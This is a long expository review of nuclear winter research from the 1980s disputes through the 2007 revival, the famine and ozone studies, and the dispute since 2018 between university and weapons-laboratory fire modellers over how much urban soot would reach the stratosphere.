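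The historian Paul Rubinson argues that his colleagues have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement. He says it influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons, drew a response in the Soviet Union, and showed that scientific arguments could be effective against the arms race. Martin had concluded in 1988 that it had achieved less than its publicists hoped, because each side interpreted it to fit what it already believed. The Australian government, for example, argued that removing American bases would not protect Australia, since a nuclear winter would reach it anyway. The two views are compatible if nuclear winter changed what people argued about more than what governments did.

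### Error, conduct and interest

Scientific errors only partly explain the scientists' loss of standing. TTAPS had overstated the average cooling and the danger from a 100-megaton war. Yet its authors sat on the expert panels, won a prize from the country's main physics society, and published their own lower estimates. In October 1988, Martin still thought the proponents held "the scientific high ground". Livermore's 1983 study had relied on many of the same assumptions about smoke but hardly figured in the dispute. It had not circulated freely and was not part of a campaign to change policy.

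The scientists' conduct did more damage to their credibility, particularly Sagan's. The early publicity, the extinction claim that the biologists' main text never discussed, and the attack on Seitz's credentials were all real failings that opponents could cite. The mistake about Kuwait hurt most because it was easy to understand and other experts on the same subject had avoided it. Opponents' interests help to explain which of these failings became famous. Seitz's charges reached a national audience through the *Wall Street Journal*. Critics called the milder cooling estimates a refutation, although cooling of that size could still cause the harvest to fail.

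No survey of scientists or the public showed how much each cause contributed. The effects of the scientists' conduct and their opponents' interests are especially hard to separate, because Sagan's call for deep cuts in the arsenals both offended scientists who wanted to stay out of politics and gave supporters of those arsenals a reason to fight him.

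## The revival of the research from 2007

By the time Sagan and Singer debated Kuwait's oil fires, few scientists were still working on nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues counted the studies that traced the effects of smoke through to a change in climate, along with selected policy papers. The number peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and was close to zero from 1994 to 2006. Then a group that included two of the TTAPS authors published new simulations, which showed that even a small nuclear war might cool the whole Earth for years.

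### Why the research stopped

Scouras and colleagues considered four explanations for the loss of interest and gave most weight to the end of the Cold War. A large nuclear war seemed much less likely, both sides were cutting their arsenals, and agencies moved their grants to other problems. This fits the lack of papers after 1994, but the number of papers had already fallen sharply four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. It also does not explain why American officials showed so little interest in the 2000s and 2010s, when India and Pakistan were enlarging their arsenals, North Korea had acquired one, and relations with Russia and China were getting worse.

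Another explanation is that nobody had a practical remedy, since many officials thought the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals that Sagan wanted would weaken deterrence. His campaign may also have made the science easier for officials to dismiss. But both problems already existed in the mid-1980s, when the Defense Nuclear Agency was paying for climate simulations. They help explain why nuclear winter had few defenders in government once the danger of war receded, but not why research boomed and then stopped.

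The fourth explanation is that the uncertainties had proved too hard to resolve. By 1990, the biggest open question was how much smoke burning cities would produce. Nobody could test this safely, and a better climate model could not answer it. Computers also limited the research. One of the last studies, by Steven Ghan in 1991, simulated only 18 months of climate in a model with two atmospheric layers. Climate modellers may have had little left to add with the tools they had. That would also explain why the work resumed once computers could simulate a decade, though a count of papers cannot show whether researchers ran out of money or of questions they could answer.

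### A hundred small bombs

Most of the people who revived the subject had worked on it in the 1980s, including Toon and Turco of TTAPS, Alan Robock and Georgiy Stenchikov. In 2007 they studied a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan in which each side explodes fifty 15-kiloton bombs, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's most crowded cities. The total yield is 1.5 megatons.

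Toon led the work on the smoke. His group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from the local population. They calculated that 1 to 5 Tg of soot would reach the upper troposphere after black rain had removed some. The well-known results use the top of that range. Five teragrams from 1,300 square kilometres is almost 4 kg of soot per square metre, so the estimate depends on the bombs hitting very dense districts.

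In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues put the 5 Tg of soot into a NASA climate model, in a single column of air over Pakistan in mid-May. They ran three ten-year simulations and compared the results with a 30-year simulation without soot. Sunlight heated the soot until it rose nearly to the top of the stratosphere. The amount in the air took six years to fall to 37 percent of its initial level, compared with about one year for particles from a volcanic eruption.

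The simulated Earth cooled by an average of about 1.25 °C for several years and was still half a degree colder after ten. Global rainfall fell by about a tenth, and most grain-growing regions of North America and Eurasia cooled by several degrees in summer. This is far milder than a nuclear winter, but it would make the world colder than in the Little Ice Age, the cool centuries before industrialisation, and would last much longer than the cold that followed the 1815 eruption of Tambora.

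The group also simulated 1 Tg of soot instead of 5 Tg, and the cooling after one year was about a fifth as large. When the group released the 5 Tg near the ground, half of it disappeared within 15 days, but the other half still rose into the stratosphere. In all these runs, the group treated the smoke as pure soot and ignored the clumping of particles.

Kuwait's smoke had stayed below 6 km, so critics had reason to doubt that soot would rise so high. Stenchikov and others simulated single plumes in finer detail and found that the plume from a burning city would keep rising, while much smaller plumes like Kuwait's would thin out too soon to do so. Forest fires have since provided better evidence than simulations can. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 and Australian fires in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, climbed further as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. But those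 fires put up no more than about 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the simulated war.

### The superpower war again

The same NASA model gave a much more severe result for a war between the United States and Russia. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) simulated 150 Tg and 50 Tg of smoke, spread over both countries during one week in May. The table compares their results with those for the regional war.

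| Smoke | Average global cooling | Fall in global rainfall | Time for the smoke to fall to 37 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | About 1.25 °C | About 10% | 6 years |
| 50 Tg | Under 4 °C | About 22% | 5.5 years |
| 150 Tg | 7 to 8 °C | About 45% | 4.6 years |

In the 150 Tg simulation, summers were more than 20 °C colder over much of North America and more than 30 °C colder over much of Eurasia. The daily low stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine. After ten years the world was still 4 °C colder than normal. At the depth of the last ice age, it was about 5 °C colder than today. Robock and his co-authors called the 150 Tg case a nuclear winter, but thought the 50 Tg case was too mild for the name.

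The modellers of the 1980s could not have seen most of this. Covey and colleagues simulated 20 days and the Los Alamos group 40. Their model atmospheres ended at 20 and 32 km, which limited how high the smoke could rise. The NASA model reached 80 km, high enough for the soot to settle in the upper stratosphere, and ran long enough to show what happened there.

The model also included a full ocean, with currents and deep water, so the group could calculate how fast the sea would cool and recover. The ocean affected the results less than the height of the smoke did. When Robock's group repeated the 5 Tg war with a simple ocean that stored heat but had no currents, the peak cooling was 1.5 °C and the recovery was somewhat slower. In both versions, the cooling lasted for years because the soot stayed in the atmosphere for years.

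### The same soot in newer models

Robock and his co-authors chose the 150 Tg figure, rather than calculating it, so that others could compare their results with earlier work. They called the total amount of smoke "the greatest uncertainty".

Later studies mostly kept the same amounts of soot. *Multi-Decadal Global Cooling and Unprecedented Ozone Loss Following a Regional Nuclear Conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) simulated the 5 Tg war with a model that included atmospheric chemistry, ocean, land and sea ice. In the simulation, the world cooled by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C at its coldest, a few years later. ScienceAlert's *This is how nuclear winter would affect every single one of us* reported that in 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock and others simulated the 150 Tg war again with a newer model, twelve years after the first attempt. Scouras and colleagues judged the two results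 consistent.

Agreement among these models, as among those of 1985, shows only what a given amount of soot would do once it was high in the atmosphere. The modellers supplied that amount themselves, so the agreement is not evidence of how much soot a war would put there.

The 150 Tg figure is only loosely tied to any particular war. In 2007 Robock's group associated it with the use of the world's entire arsenal, about 5,000 megatons. A later scenario reaches the same amount with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, or 440 megatons, all on urban targets. The substance also changed, from a mixture of soot, paler smoke and dust in 2007 to black carbon in later papers. The 2007 mixture absorbed only about a third as much sunlight per gram as the pure soot assumed for the regional war. SCOPE, by contrast, had expected about 30 Tg of soot from a 6,000-megaton war.

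In 2019, Toon and his colleagues made a new estimate for a larger war between India and Pakistan, set in 2025. They expected 250 to 500 bombs of 15 to 100 kilotons to produce 16 to 47 Tg of soot. They still estimated the burned area from Hiroshima and the amount of fuel from population, assumptions that fire modellers at the weapons laboratories have disputed since 2018.

### From cooling to famine

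The death tolls now quoted most often come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and others. They fed the simulated weather into models of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and of ocean fisheries, then estimated how much food each country would have. Even the 5 Tg war reduced the calories in the world's crops by about 7 percent over five years, which would be the largest drop since international records began in 1961. The loss was about 50 percent with 47 Tg and about 90 percent with 150 Tg.

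| Soot | Bombs | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column is the source of the headline that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people. It combines the climate results with several assumptions about how people would behave:

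- Every country stops exporting food.
- People eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock, and the animals get the rest.
- All stored food is gone by the end of the first year.
- Each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can, and nothing to the others.
- Farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places, and nobody produces substitutes such as seaweed or protein from bacteria.

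Xia acknowledged in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* that the study had to simplify how the food system would respond. The assumption that trade would end is especially important for the smallest war, where it affects the estimate at least as much as the cold does. By the study's own figures, an end to trade would leave about 5 percent of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food even if harvests stayed normal. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg case, where people also eat some of the animals' grain.

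With 47 Tg, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally around the world. The researchers thought equal sharing unlikely, since hundreds of millions of people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew more than enough food. With 150 Tg, no such measure would provide enough for everyone. Eliminating household waste would reduce the number without food only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

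These estimates omit the loss of fuel, fertiliser and machinery, as well as crop damage from radiation and ultraviolet light, which biases them downward. Other choices bias them upward, including the assumptions that farmers would not adapt and that the bombs would kill nobody, leaving the full 2010 population to feed. The totals are best read as the number of people that local harvests could not feed under the study's assumptions, not as forecasts of deaths.

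Other researchers are now extending this work. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria that uses an international network of crop modellers to study hunger after a nuclear war. In 2026, Cheryl Harrison, Robock, Toon, Xia and others published a paper on making the climate and impact results accessible to researchers elsewhere. This will help others check the results for crops and fisheries, but the data start with soot already in the atmosphere and do not cover how it gets there.

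### Ozone and ultraviolet light

The TTAPS authors had warned in 1990 that rising soot would damage the ozone layer. Using a newer model, Mills and colleagues found that the 5 Tg war would remove 20 to 25 percent of the world's ozone. The ultraviolet index in June would reach 12 to 21 over the most populated parts of North America and southern Europe, which is above the 11 that the World Health Organization uses as its threshold for extreme exposure.

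In 2025 Simchan Yook and colleagues raised the estimate of ozone loss by including the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release. With the same 5 Tg of soot, they simulated a loss of about 40 percent of ozone globally and more than 80 percent in the Arctic.

In May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented simulations in which a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 Tg of soot harmed the ozone layer more than a war between the United States and Russia that produced 16 Tg. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports that this happened because rising air in the tropics carried the smaller war's pollutants higher and kept them up longer. Ultraviolet light increased by up to 30 percent even in tropical areas. Zhuo's 16 Tg is about a tenth of the amount Robock and Xia used for a war between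 the United States and Russia.

Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated the effect on skin cancer. They used existing simulations with 5 and 150 Tg, including Yook's:

- After the 5 Tg war, skin cancer kills an extra 5,300 to 9,800 people in the first 10 to 15 years, and about 21,000 to 75,000 over a century.
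- After the 150 Tg war, it kills about 8,500 fewer people in the first 15 years, because the soot blocks the ultraviolet light before the ozone loss can let more of it in. Only later, in the eighth and ninth years, does the ultraviolet light that burns skin reach about 40 percent above normal.

The range of cancer estimates for the smaller war comes partly from the models' different normal levels of ultraviolet light. Both simulations peaked at nearly the same level, but Yook's started from a lower one, so its relative increase, which the cancer estimate is based on, was larger.

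Skin cancer would be a minor part of the harm. Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000, nearly as many as the highest estimate of extra deaths over a century. The figure for the 150 Tg war has little practical meaning, since it assumes that the world's whole population in 2000 survives and spends as much time outdoors as before. Damage to crops could matter much more, but Xu and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how the extra ultraviolet light would affect agriculture.

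### Self-assured destruction

Like Sagan, Robock and his co-authors drew a strategic conclusion from their simulations. They wrote that a full-scale nuclear attack would disrupt the food supply so badly that "it would be suicide for the attacking country". As in Sagan's version of the argument, the attacker would starve even if the enemy never fired back. Ross sees this idea, called self-assured destruction, behind much of the research since 2007.

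The new results strengthen the argument in one respect by lengthening the period an attacker would have to survive, from a few dark months in Sagan's account to years without a normal harvest in the 150 Tg case. In the famine study, the calories available in the United States and Russia fall by about 99 percent in the second year.

The 150 Tg figure, however, comes from a war in which cities burn in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries, so it does not apply to an unanswered attack. A successful first strike would burn only the victim's territory, and many of its targets would be silos and bases. The famine study suggests that with 16 Tg, Americans could keep their food supply nearly normal by eating half of the grain now fed to animals. Whether an attack would be suicidal therefore depends on how much soot it alone would produce. Scouras and colleagues recommend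 that future studies include attacks on military forces.

The argument also works poorly for the regional war that revived the research. In the 5 Tg case, available calories fall by about 5 percent in India and 1 percent in Pakistan, compared with 11 percent in the United States and 14 percent in China. The two countries at war suffer less from the change in climate than countries that took no part. The climate effects therefore give other governments a strong reason to prevent such a war, but do little to deter India and Pakistan from fighting it.

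The main objection concerns deterrence. A government that believes a large attack would be suicidal must believe the same of a large retaliation. Scouras and colleagues suggest that the United States does not publicise the danger because adversaries might conclude that it had deterred itself from using its weapons. An enemy who doubted the science could then exploit the caution of one who accepted it. Scouras and colleagues also point out that the direct effects of nuclear war should already deter any rational leader, so the prospect of famine may add little deterrence.

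That last point is weakest in the kind of crisis where self-assured destruction is meant to apply, when a leader thinks a first strike could prevent retaliation. Climate damage would still harm the attacker's own country if the strike burned enough. The worry about self-deterrence is harder to answer, because a retaliatory strike could damage the climate in the same way as a first strike.

Robock and his co-authors proposed that the United States and Russia immediately cut their arsenals to the size of Britain's, France's or China's, which they estimated at 200 to 350 weapons each. They thought this would preserve deterrence and greatly reduce the risk of nuclear winter. But their work had shown that 100 small bombs, far fewer than Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, could cool the world. They accepted that only complete disarmament would remove the danger. Scouras and colleagues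 doubt that disarmament will happen in the foreseeable future. They also think a country with few weapons would still aim them at cities, a problem that Sagan's proposal had faced too.

Non-nuclear countries were more receptive to the research than nuclear ones. According to Ross, the prospect of severe climatic disruption was an important reason countries signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The research appealed to them because, whatever its implications for deterrence, it showed how a war between other countries could starve their own people.

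### Who paid for the revival

In the 1980s most of the money for nuclear winter research came from government, including the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. The National Science Foundation also supported the 2007 simulations, through grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Later, a Swiss foreign ministry task force on disarmament and a Swedish group, Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, each paid for a study of the regional war. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making organisation, supported Toon's 2019 estimate and many of the studies of food, fisheries and oceans. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency paid for separate studies at its own laboratories.

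Scouras and colleagues take this shift as a sign that government interest had waned. They describe the recent funders as mainly foundations and private organisations concerned with disarmament. A funder's views do not make a simulation wrong, and the weapons agency has interests too, though critics could use this funding to revive the old charge that the research is political.

Money probably had more influence on which questions researchers studied. Running a climate or crop model with 5 or 150 Tg of soot costs relatively little. Finding out what would burn in particular cities requires surveys of buildings, fuel and local weather, and Scouras and colleagues think most groups made broad assumptions instead because their budgets were limited. They want the federal government to pay for that work, partly because officials would then find it harder to ignore the results.

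## The weapons laboratories' fire models and the dispute since 2018

The famine and ozone studies started with soot that was already high in the atmosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, led by the atmospheric scientist Jon Reisner, simulated the fires that would have to lift it there. The group modeled the hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan that Toon and Robock had studied in 2007, and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and Toon replied that the group had simulated the wrong kind of fire. In 2020 researchers at Livermore found that the effect on climate depended on what burned. Fires in dense city districts could cool the world, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect.

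### One simulated fire, used a hundred times

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues linked three kinds of model. The first followed the nuclear fireball as it grew and rose. The second simulated how the fire started and spread along the ground, and how high it carried its smoke. The third simulated the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. The group simulated one fire in detail and used its smoke results for all hundred explosions.

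The group laid out the fuel for the simulated fire from satellite images of a suburban district of Atlanta, which it treated as a generic suburb. It assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, rather than modeling the chemistry that produces soot. It ran the fire in two ways, once with the buildings standing and once with the blast reducing them to rubble, which covers some of the fuel. The standing buildings burned more fiercely and sent up a stronger plume.

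A hundred fires with standing buildings produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg in the university studies. With rubble, which the group considered more realistic, they produced about 3.2 Tg. About 0.2 Tg of that, or 6 percent, reached the stratosphere during the 40 minutes the fire model covered. Nearly all the rest stayed below about 12 km, where weather could wash it out.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison published by Nagasaki University, traces the disagreement to the soot estimate and the type of fire. The climate model was not the source. When the Los Alamos group gave it 5 Tg of soot at a height of 9 to 13 km, temperature and rainfall changed about as much as in earlier studies. With the soot at the heights calculated by the group's own fire model, the effect on global temperature was much smaller, lasted no more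 than five years and was concentrated in the far north. The group judged significant global cooling "highly unlikely" in such a war. It added that none of its simulations had produced a nuclear winter, but Robock's group had claimed only a milder cooling for this war, about 1.25 °C.

### Robock, Toon and Bardeen object

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published their objections in the same journal in 2019. They argued that the Los Alamos simulation had kept the smoke low by using too little fuel, too much wind, dry air and a short run time, and that it had never produced a firestorm.

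Their first complaint was about the choice of Atlanta. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) identifies the simulated district as the area around the East Lake country club. It cites an estimate by Robock and his co-authors that the whole simulated area held about 9 kg of fuel per square metre, and the target area only 1.4 kg. A firestorm usually needs about 40 kg per square metre, with half the buildings burning at the same time over at least 1.3 square kilometres and a wind below 3.6 metres per second.

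The Los Alamos group answered each point in its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). Its critics had pointed to winds of 6 metres per second or more above the ground. The group explained that the air near the ground moved at only 2.4 metres per second, slow enough for a firestorm. This reply is sound on whether a firestorm could form, but it does not fully answer the objection, because faster wind higher up mixes clean air into a plume and reduces the height it reaches.

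The group ran new simulations with much heavier fuel loads. The most extreme had about 730 kg per square metre, roughly four times as much as wartime Hamburg. The total soot from a hundred such fires increased to about 24 Tg and the amount reaching the stratosphere to 1.5 Tg, again about 6 percent. This is the best evidence for the Los Alamos position, since it suggests that adding fuel does not by itself send a larger share of the soot into the stratosphere. But the model still had dry air, and only a small part of the fuel burned before the simulation ended.

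The group defended the short simulations by arguing that soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes mostly from the first stage of a fire. The few firestorms on record do not fit this well. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that the Hamburg fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six hours. The Hiroshima fire followed a similar course, so a 40-minute simulation would have ended long before either fire peaked.

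Los Alamos conceded that its 2018 simulations had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. It also agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research. This was a large concession, because moisture turned out to matter more than any other factor in later simulations of the smoke plumes.

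### Fuel, heat and soot

Concrete buildings contain furniture, paper, doors and plastics that burn. Surveys cited by the National Academies found an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor in homes in Kanpur, India, and 32 kg in offices in Islamabad, Pakistan. The amount per square metre of ground also depends on how tall the buildings are and how closely they stand. If homes like those in Kanpur covered 40 percent of the ground, two-storey buildings would supply 24 kg per square metre of the district, which is below the usual minimum for a firestorm, while five-storey buildings would supply 60 kg, which is above it.

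Collapsed concrete could bury much of that fuel and keep it from burning. Estimates from the 1970s suggest that rubble may reduce the first fires by 30 to 40 percent in some cases. Nagasaki, which had less fuel and hills that shielded part of the city from the heat, had a fire only about a quarter the size of Hiroshima's. Concrete is therefore a good reason to doubt that every bomb would cause a firestorm, but a weak reason to assume that none would.

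The table compares fuel loads, with the last row calculated from the university groups' own assumptions. Toon and his colleagues assumed in 2019 that each kilogram of burned fuel yields 20 grams of soot. At that rate, producing 5 Tg of soot requires burning at least 250 Tg of fuel across the hundred fires, which cover about 1,300 square kilometres.

| Place | Fuel per square metre of ground |
|---|---|
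| The Atlanta district simulated at Los Alamos | About 9 kg |
| American cities, average | 14 to 21 kg |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 39 kg |
| Usual minimum for a firestorm | About 40 kg |
| Hamburg, 1943 | 146 to 195 kg |
| Needed for 5 Tg of soot from a hundred fires | About 190 kg |

The university figure thus requires each of the hundred bombs to burn a district as rich in fuel as Hamburg. Toon's group reached such amounts by multiplying population density by 11 tonnes of fuel per person, so about 17,000 people per square kilometre would supply that much. The most crowded parts of South Asian cities are that dense, but the 11 tonnes came from estimates for the developed world. Even within Washington, D.C., a later survey found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

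The two sides' soot totals are similar only because Los Alamos modeled much less fuel burning but much more soot from each kilogram. It turned all its carbon into soot, in effect assuming 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, fifty times Toon's figure. Its 3.7 Tg of soot came from only about 3.7 Tg of fuel, nearly seventy times less than Toon's figures imply. At Toon's 20 grams per kilogram, the same fires would have made about 0.07 Tg of soot.

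Los Alamos called its conversion an upper bound, which is true of the soot produced from a given amount of fuel but not of the climate effect, because a fire that burns far less fuel also releases far less heat to lift its smoke. Toon's figure, however, may be too high. Measurements of burning buildings average 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, and at that rate his 250 Tg of fuel would produce about 1.9 Tg of soot. Burning oil produces much more, with 39 and 53 grams per kilogram measured over the slicks from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, so the amount of soot depends partly on whether refineries and fuel depots are among the targets.

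Fuel affects the height of the smoke through the rate at which the fire gives off heat. If L kilograms burn on each square metre over a time t, and each kilogram releases an energy H, the heat output per square metre is

F = LH/t

For wood, H is about 15 million joules per kilogram. The 9 kg in Atlanta, burned in an hour, would give about 38 kilowatts per square metre. Hamburg's 156 kg, burned over six hours, would give about 108 kilowatts. Hamburg had about seventeen times as much fuel, but its fire would have been only about three times as intense. The rest of the fuel made the fire last longer, which a short simulation cannot show.

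### Livermore's answer, and the part played by water

Livermore's 2020 study, by Benjamin Wagman, Katherine Lundquist and others, examined how much the result depended on such choices. The group simulated plumes from fires with intensities of 10 to 160 kilowatts per square metre in different weather, then put the smoke into a global climate model. The National Academies report has the best public summary of the fire results. Smoke from the weaker fires stopped rising at 2 to 4 km and had a negligible effect on climate. Hotter fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere, where sunlight could lift it further, and the climate effect increased with the amount that got there.

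If the bombs ignited dense urban areas, the world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C in the Livermore model, about three times as much as after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, ZME Science reported. This cooling is within the range that Robock's group and others had found for 5 Tg of soot, and is well short of a nuclear winter. Fires only in suburbs had little or no effect. One laboratory had thus obtained results close to those of both camps by changing where the fires burned.

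The Livermore group also included water vapour, which Los Alamos had left out. As moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the air higher. When the Livermore group switched off this heating in its model, the soot settled at about 8 km instead of 15 km.

A dry plume has great difficulty reaching the stratosphere because it cools faster with height than the surrounding air does. Rising dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the surrounding air is typically only about 6 °C colder with each kilometre, so the plume loses about 4 °C of its temperature advantage per kilometre. To climb from 1 km to a tropical stratosphere that begins at 15 km, it must start nearly 60 °C warmer than its surroundings, even if it mixes with no outside air.

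Real plumes mix with the surrounding air, and smaller plumes mix more. A plume from a fire 10 km in radius would need to be about 66 °C warmer than the air around it, and one from a fire 1 km in radius about 300 °C warmer. Simulated city fires heat the air at a height of 1 km by only about 20 to 30 °C. A larger fire reduces the temperature difference needed, but on these figures no plausible size is enough without condensation.

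Humidity changes the outcome even in the stable atmosphere that Los Alamos had used, where the stratosphere begins at 12 km. These results are for a fire 2 km in radius that gives off 40 kilowatts per square metre, an estimate of the fire in the 2018 study:

| Relative humidity | Where the soot gathers |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | About 5 km |
| Up to 20 percent | Much as in dry air |
| About 40 percent | The middle of the troposphere |
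| About 50 percent | The upper troposphere |
| 70 percent | About 12 km, the bottom of the stratosphere |

A fire with Atlanta's modest fuel load could put smoke at the edge of the stratosphere on a humid day. This is the most serious problem for the conclusion Los Alamos drew in 2018. South Asia is very humid during the monsoon but can be dry at other times, so the date of the war could matter as much as the number of bombs.

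Redfern and colleagues, most of them at the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They ran 16 simulations of fires 2 and 4 km in radius, which they chose to match bombs of 15 and 100 kilotons. Moisture had the greatest influence on how much smoke reached the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere. Faster winds and a stable layer of air near the ground kept the smoke lower.

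Toon was one of the authors, but the paper supports his case only with qualifications. The model came from wildfire research, and its heaviest available fuel was logging debris at 13 kg per square metre. Most of that burned in an early burst, none of the fires became a firestorm, and the authors wrote that their results may best represent forest fires. They also listed ways the model might overstate the smoke. One is that it treats smoke as a passive tracer, which rain cannot wash out. Most simulations of this kind share this limitation, including those behind the humidity results above. The moisture that lifts a plume also makes rain, which could remove some of the soot.

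The laboratories, too, have little data on fires. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Blazing partnerships* (2024), Reisner explained that some of his data come from small experimental fires, which usually resemble wildfires more than burning cities. More recent modelling has also made the most progress on wildfires. *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025), for example, deals with the storm clouds that large fires create. In August 2026, Stephen Welch, a fire researcher at the University of Edinburgh, also said on the Fire Science Show, a podcast for fire engineers, that the outcome depends on whether some of the smoke rises high enough and stays there long enough.

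### What the smoke from Canada and Australia showed

Los Alamos had cited large forest fires to support its conclusion that soot would stay low, but within two years such fires had become some of the best evidence that soot can rise.

The Canadian smoke of August 2017 circled the globe, and satellites could still detect some of it eight months later, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*. Toon, Robock and others reproduced the plume in a climate model in a 2019 paper in *Science*. To match how slowly it faded, they had to assume that sunlight and chemical reactions destroyed the organic part of the smoke much more slowly than researchers had assumed in earlier nuclear winter studies. One co-author told the magazine that the result supported the predictions for a small nuclear war.

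The Australian smoke was a stronger demonstration of self-lofting, with part of it climbing from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020. Simulations matched the climb when they assumed that only about 2.5 percent of the smoke was soot and the rest was paler organic material. Smoke from burning buildings is much darker, and soot made up about a fifth of its mass in the measurements that the National Academies compiled. City smoke that got as high as the Australian smoke should therefore absorb more sunlight and rise faster. But several nuclear war simulations have assumed pure soot, which would rise even faster and higher. That assumption probably exaggerates how long the effects would last.

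The Australian fires also provide an estimate of the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies concluded from combined satellite estimates that the fires produced about 7.5 Tg of particles, of which about 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere. Allowing for the errors in both figures gave an average share of 28 percent, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points. That average is more than four times the Los Alamos share of 6 percent, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out the lower figure.

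Russell Seitz, the critic of the 1980s, drew the opposite conclusion from the Canadian evidence. In an online comment on *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, the paper about the plume, Seitz (2019) argued that it confirmed the "once in a blue moon" rarity of such events, which TTAPS had presumed would be the norm. He was right that few wildfires do this. The world's wildfires emit roughly 2 to 4 Tg of soot every year, nearly as much as the simulated war, but this has little effect on the climate because most of the soot stays low. But he was wrong about TTAPS, whose baseline put only about 3.5 of its 46 Tg of urban soot into the stratosphere, or 8 percent, close to what Los Alamos calculated 35 years later.

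Wildfires cannot show how a city would burn. A forest fire usually advances as a line, which lets clean air into the plume from both sides. A nuclear explosion would ignite a whole area at once, and simulations show that such fires send smoke higher than line fires of the same area. Cities can also hold far more fuel than forests. These differences support the university scientists' case. But concrete in a city could collapse over the fuel, and the wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere did so on days when the weather helped, which it might not on the day of an attack. The Canadian and Australian smoke is good evidence of what happens after soot reaches about 12 km, but much weaker evidence of how much soot from Lahore or Delhi would get that high.

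### Do employers shape the findings?

The historian Andrew Ross, whose earlier work traced the feud between Sagan and Teller, argued in October 2025 that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would probably cause severe climatic disruption, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally found that it would not. He attributes the division to institutional interests, since the laboratories design weapons able to carry out a first strike, and self-assured destruction would weaken the case for those weapons.

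Ross's strongest evidence is about how the laboratories behave. He writes that their scientists have much greater resources but do not work with university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' projects from conferences and publications. He also objects that laboratory scientists refer to "the nuclear winter community" as if they were not part of the same field. The complaint about openness has some independent support, because the Los Alamos group did not report how much heat its simulated fire gave off at the ground. Other researchers have had to estimate it from the published images and fuel loads.

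He also quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who spoke to the National Academies committee in September 2023. Asked a technical question about soot, Dubey turned to national security, said that other nations were less "science-driven" than the United States, and urged scientists to be "very even handed". Ross interprets this as a preference for moderate estimates, whatever the observations show. The remark suggests that a laboratory scientist had the strategic consequences in mind. But it is weak evidence of how a group of modellers chose its fuel loads, and being even-handed need not mean preferring the lower number.

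The division by employer is also less neat than Ross suggests. Livermore belongs to the same weapons agency as Los Alamos, and its 2020 study found that burning dense cities could cool the world by more than 1 °C. The laboratory's *Modeling Nuclear Cloud Rise and Fallout in Complex Environments* lists that study among the results of a project the laboratory itself funded. Ross cites only one recent climate study from a weapons laboratory, the one from Los Alamos. The older record is mixed as well. Livermore estimated nearly as much smoke as TTAPS in 1983, and Los Alamos was the first to simulate self-lofting in three dimensions.

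The two groups sometimes work together. Katherine Lundquist of Livermore, a co-author of the 2020 study, served with university scientists on the committee that wrote the National Academies report. The Energy Department's civilian science office and the weapons agency both helped pay for the Los Alamos study.

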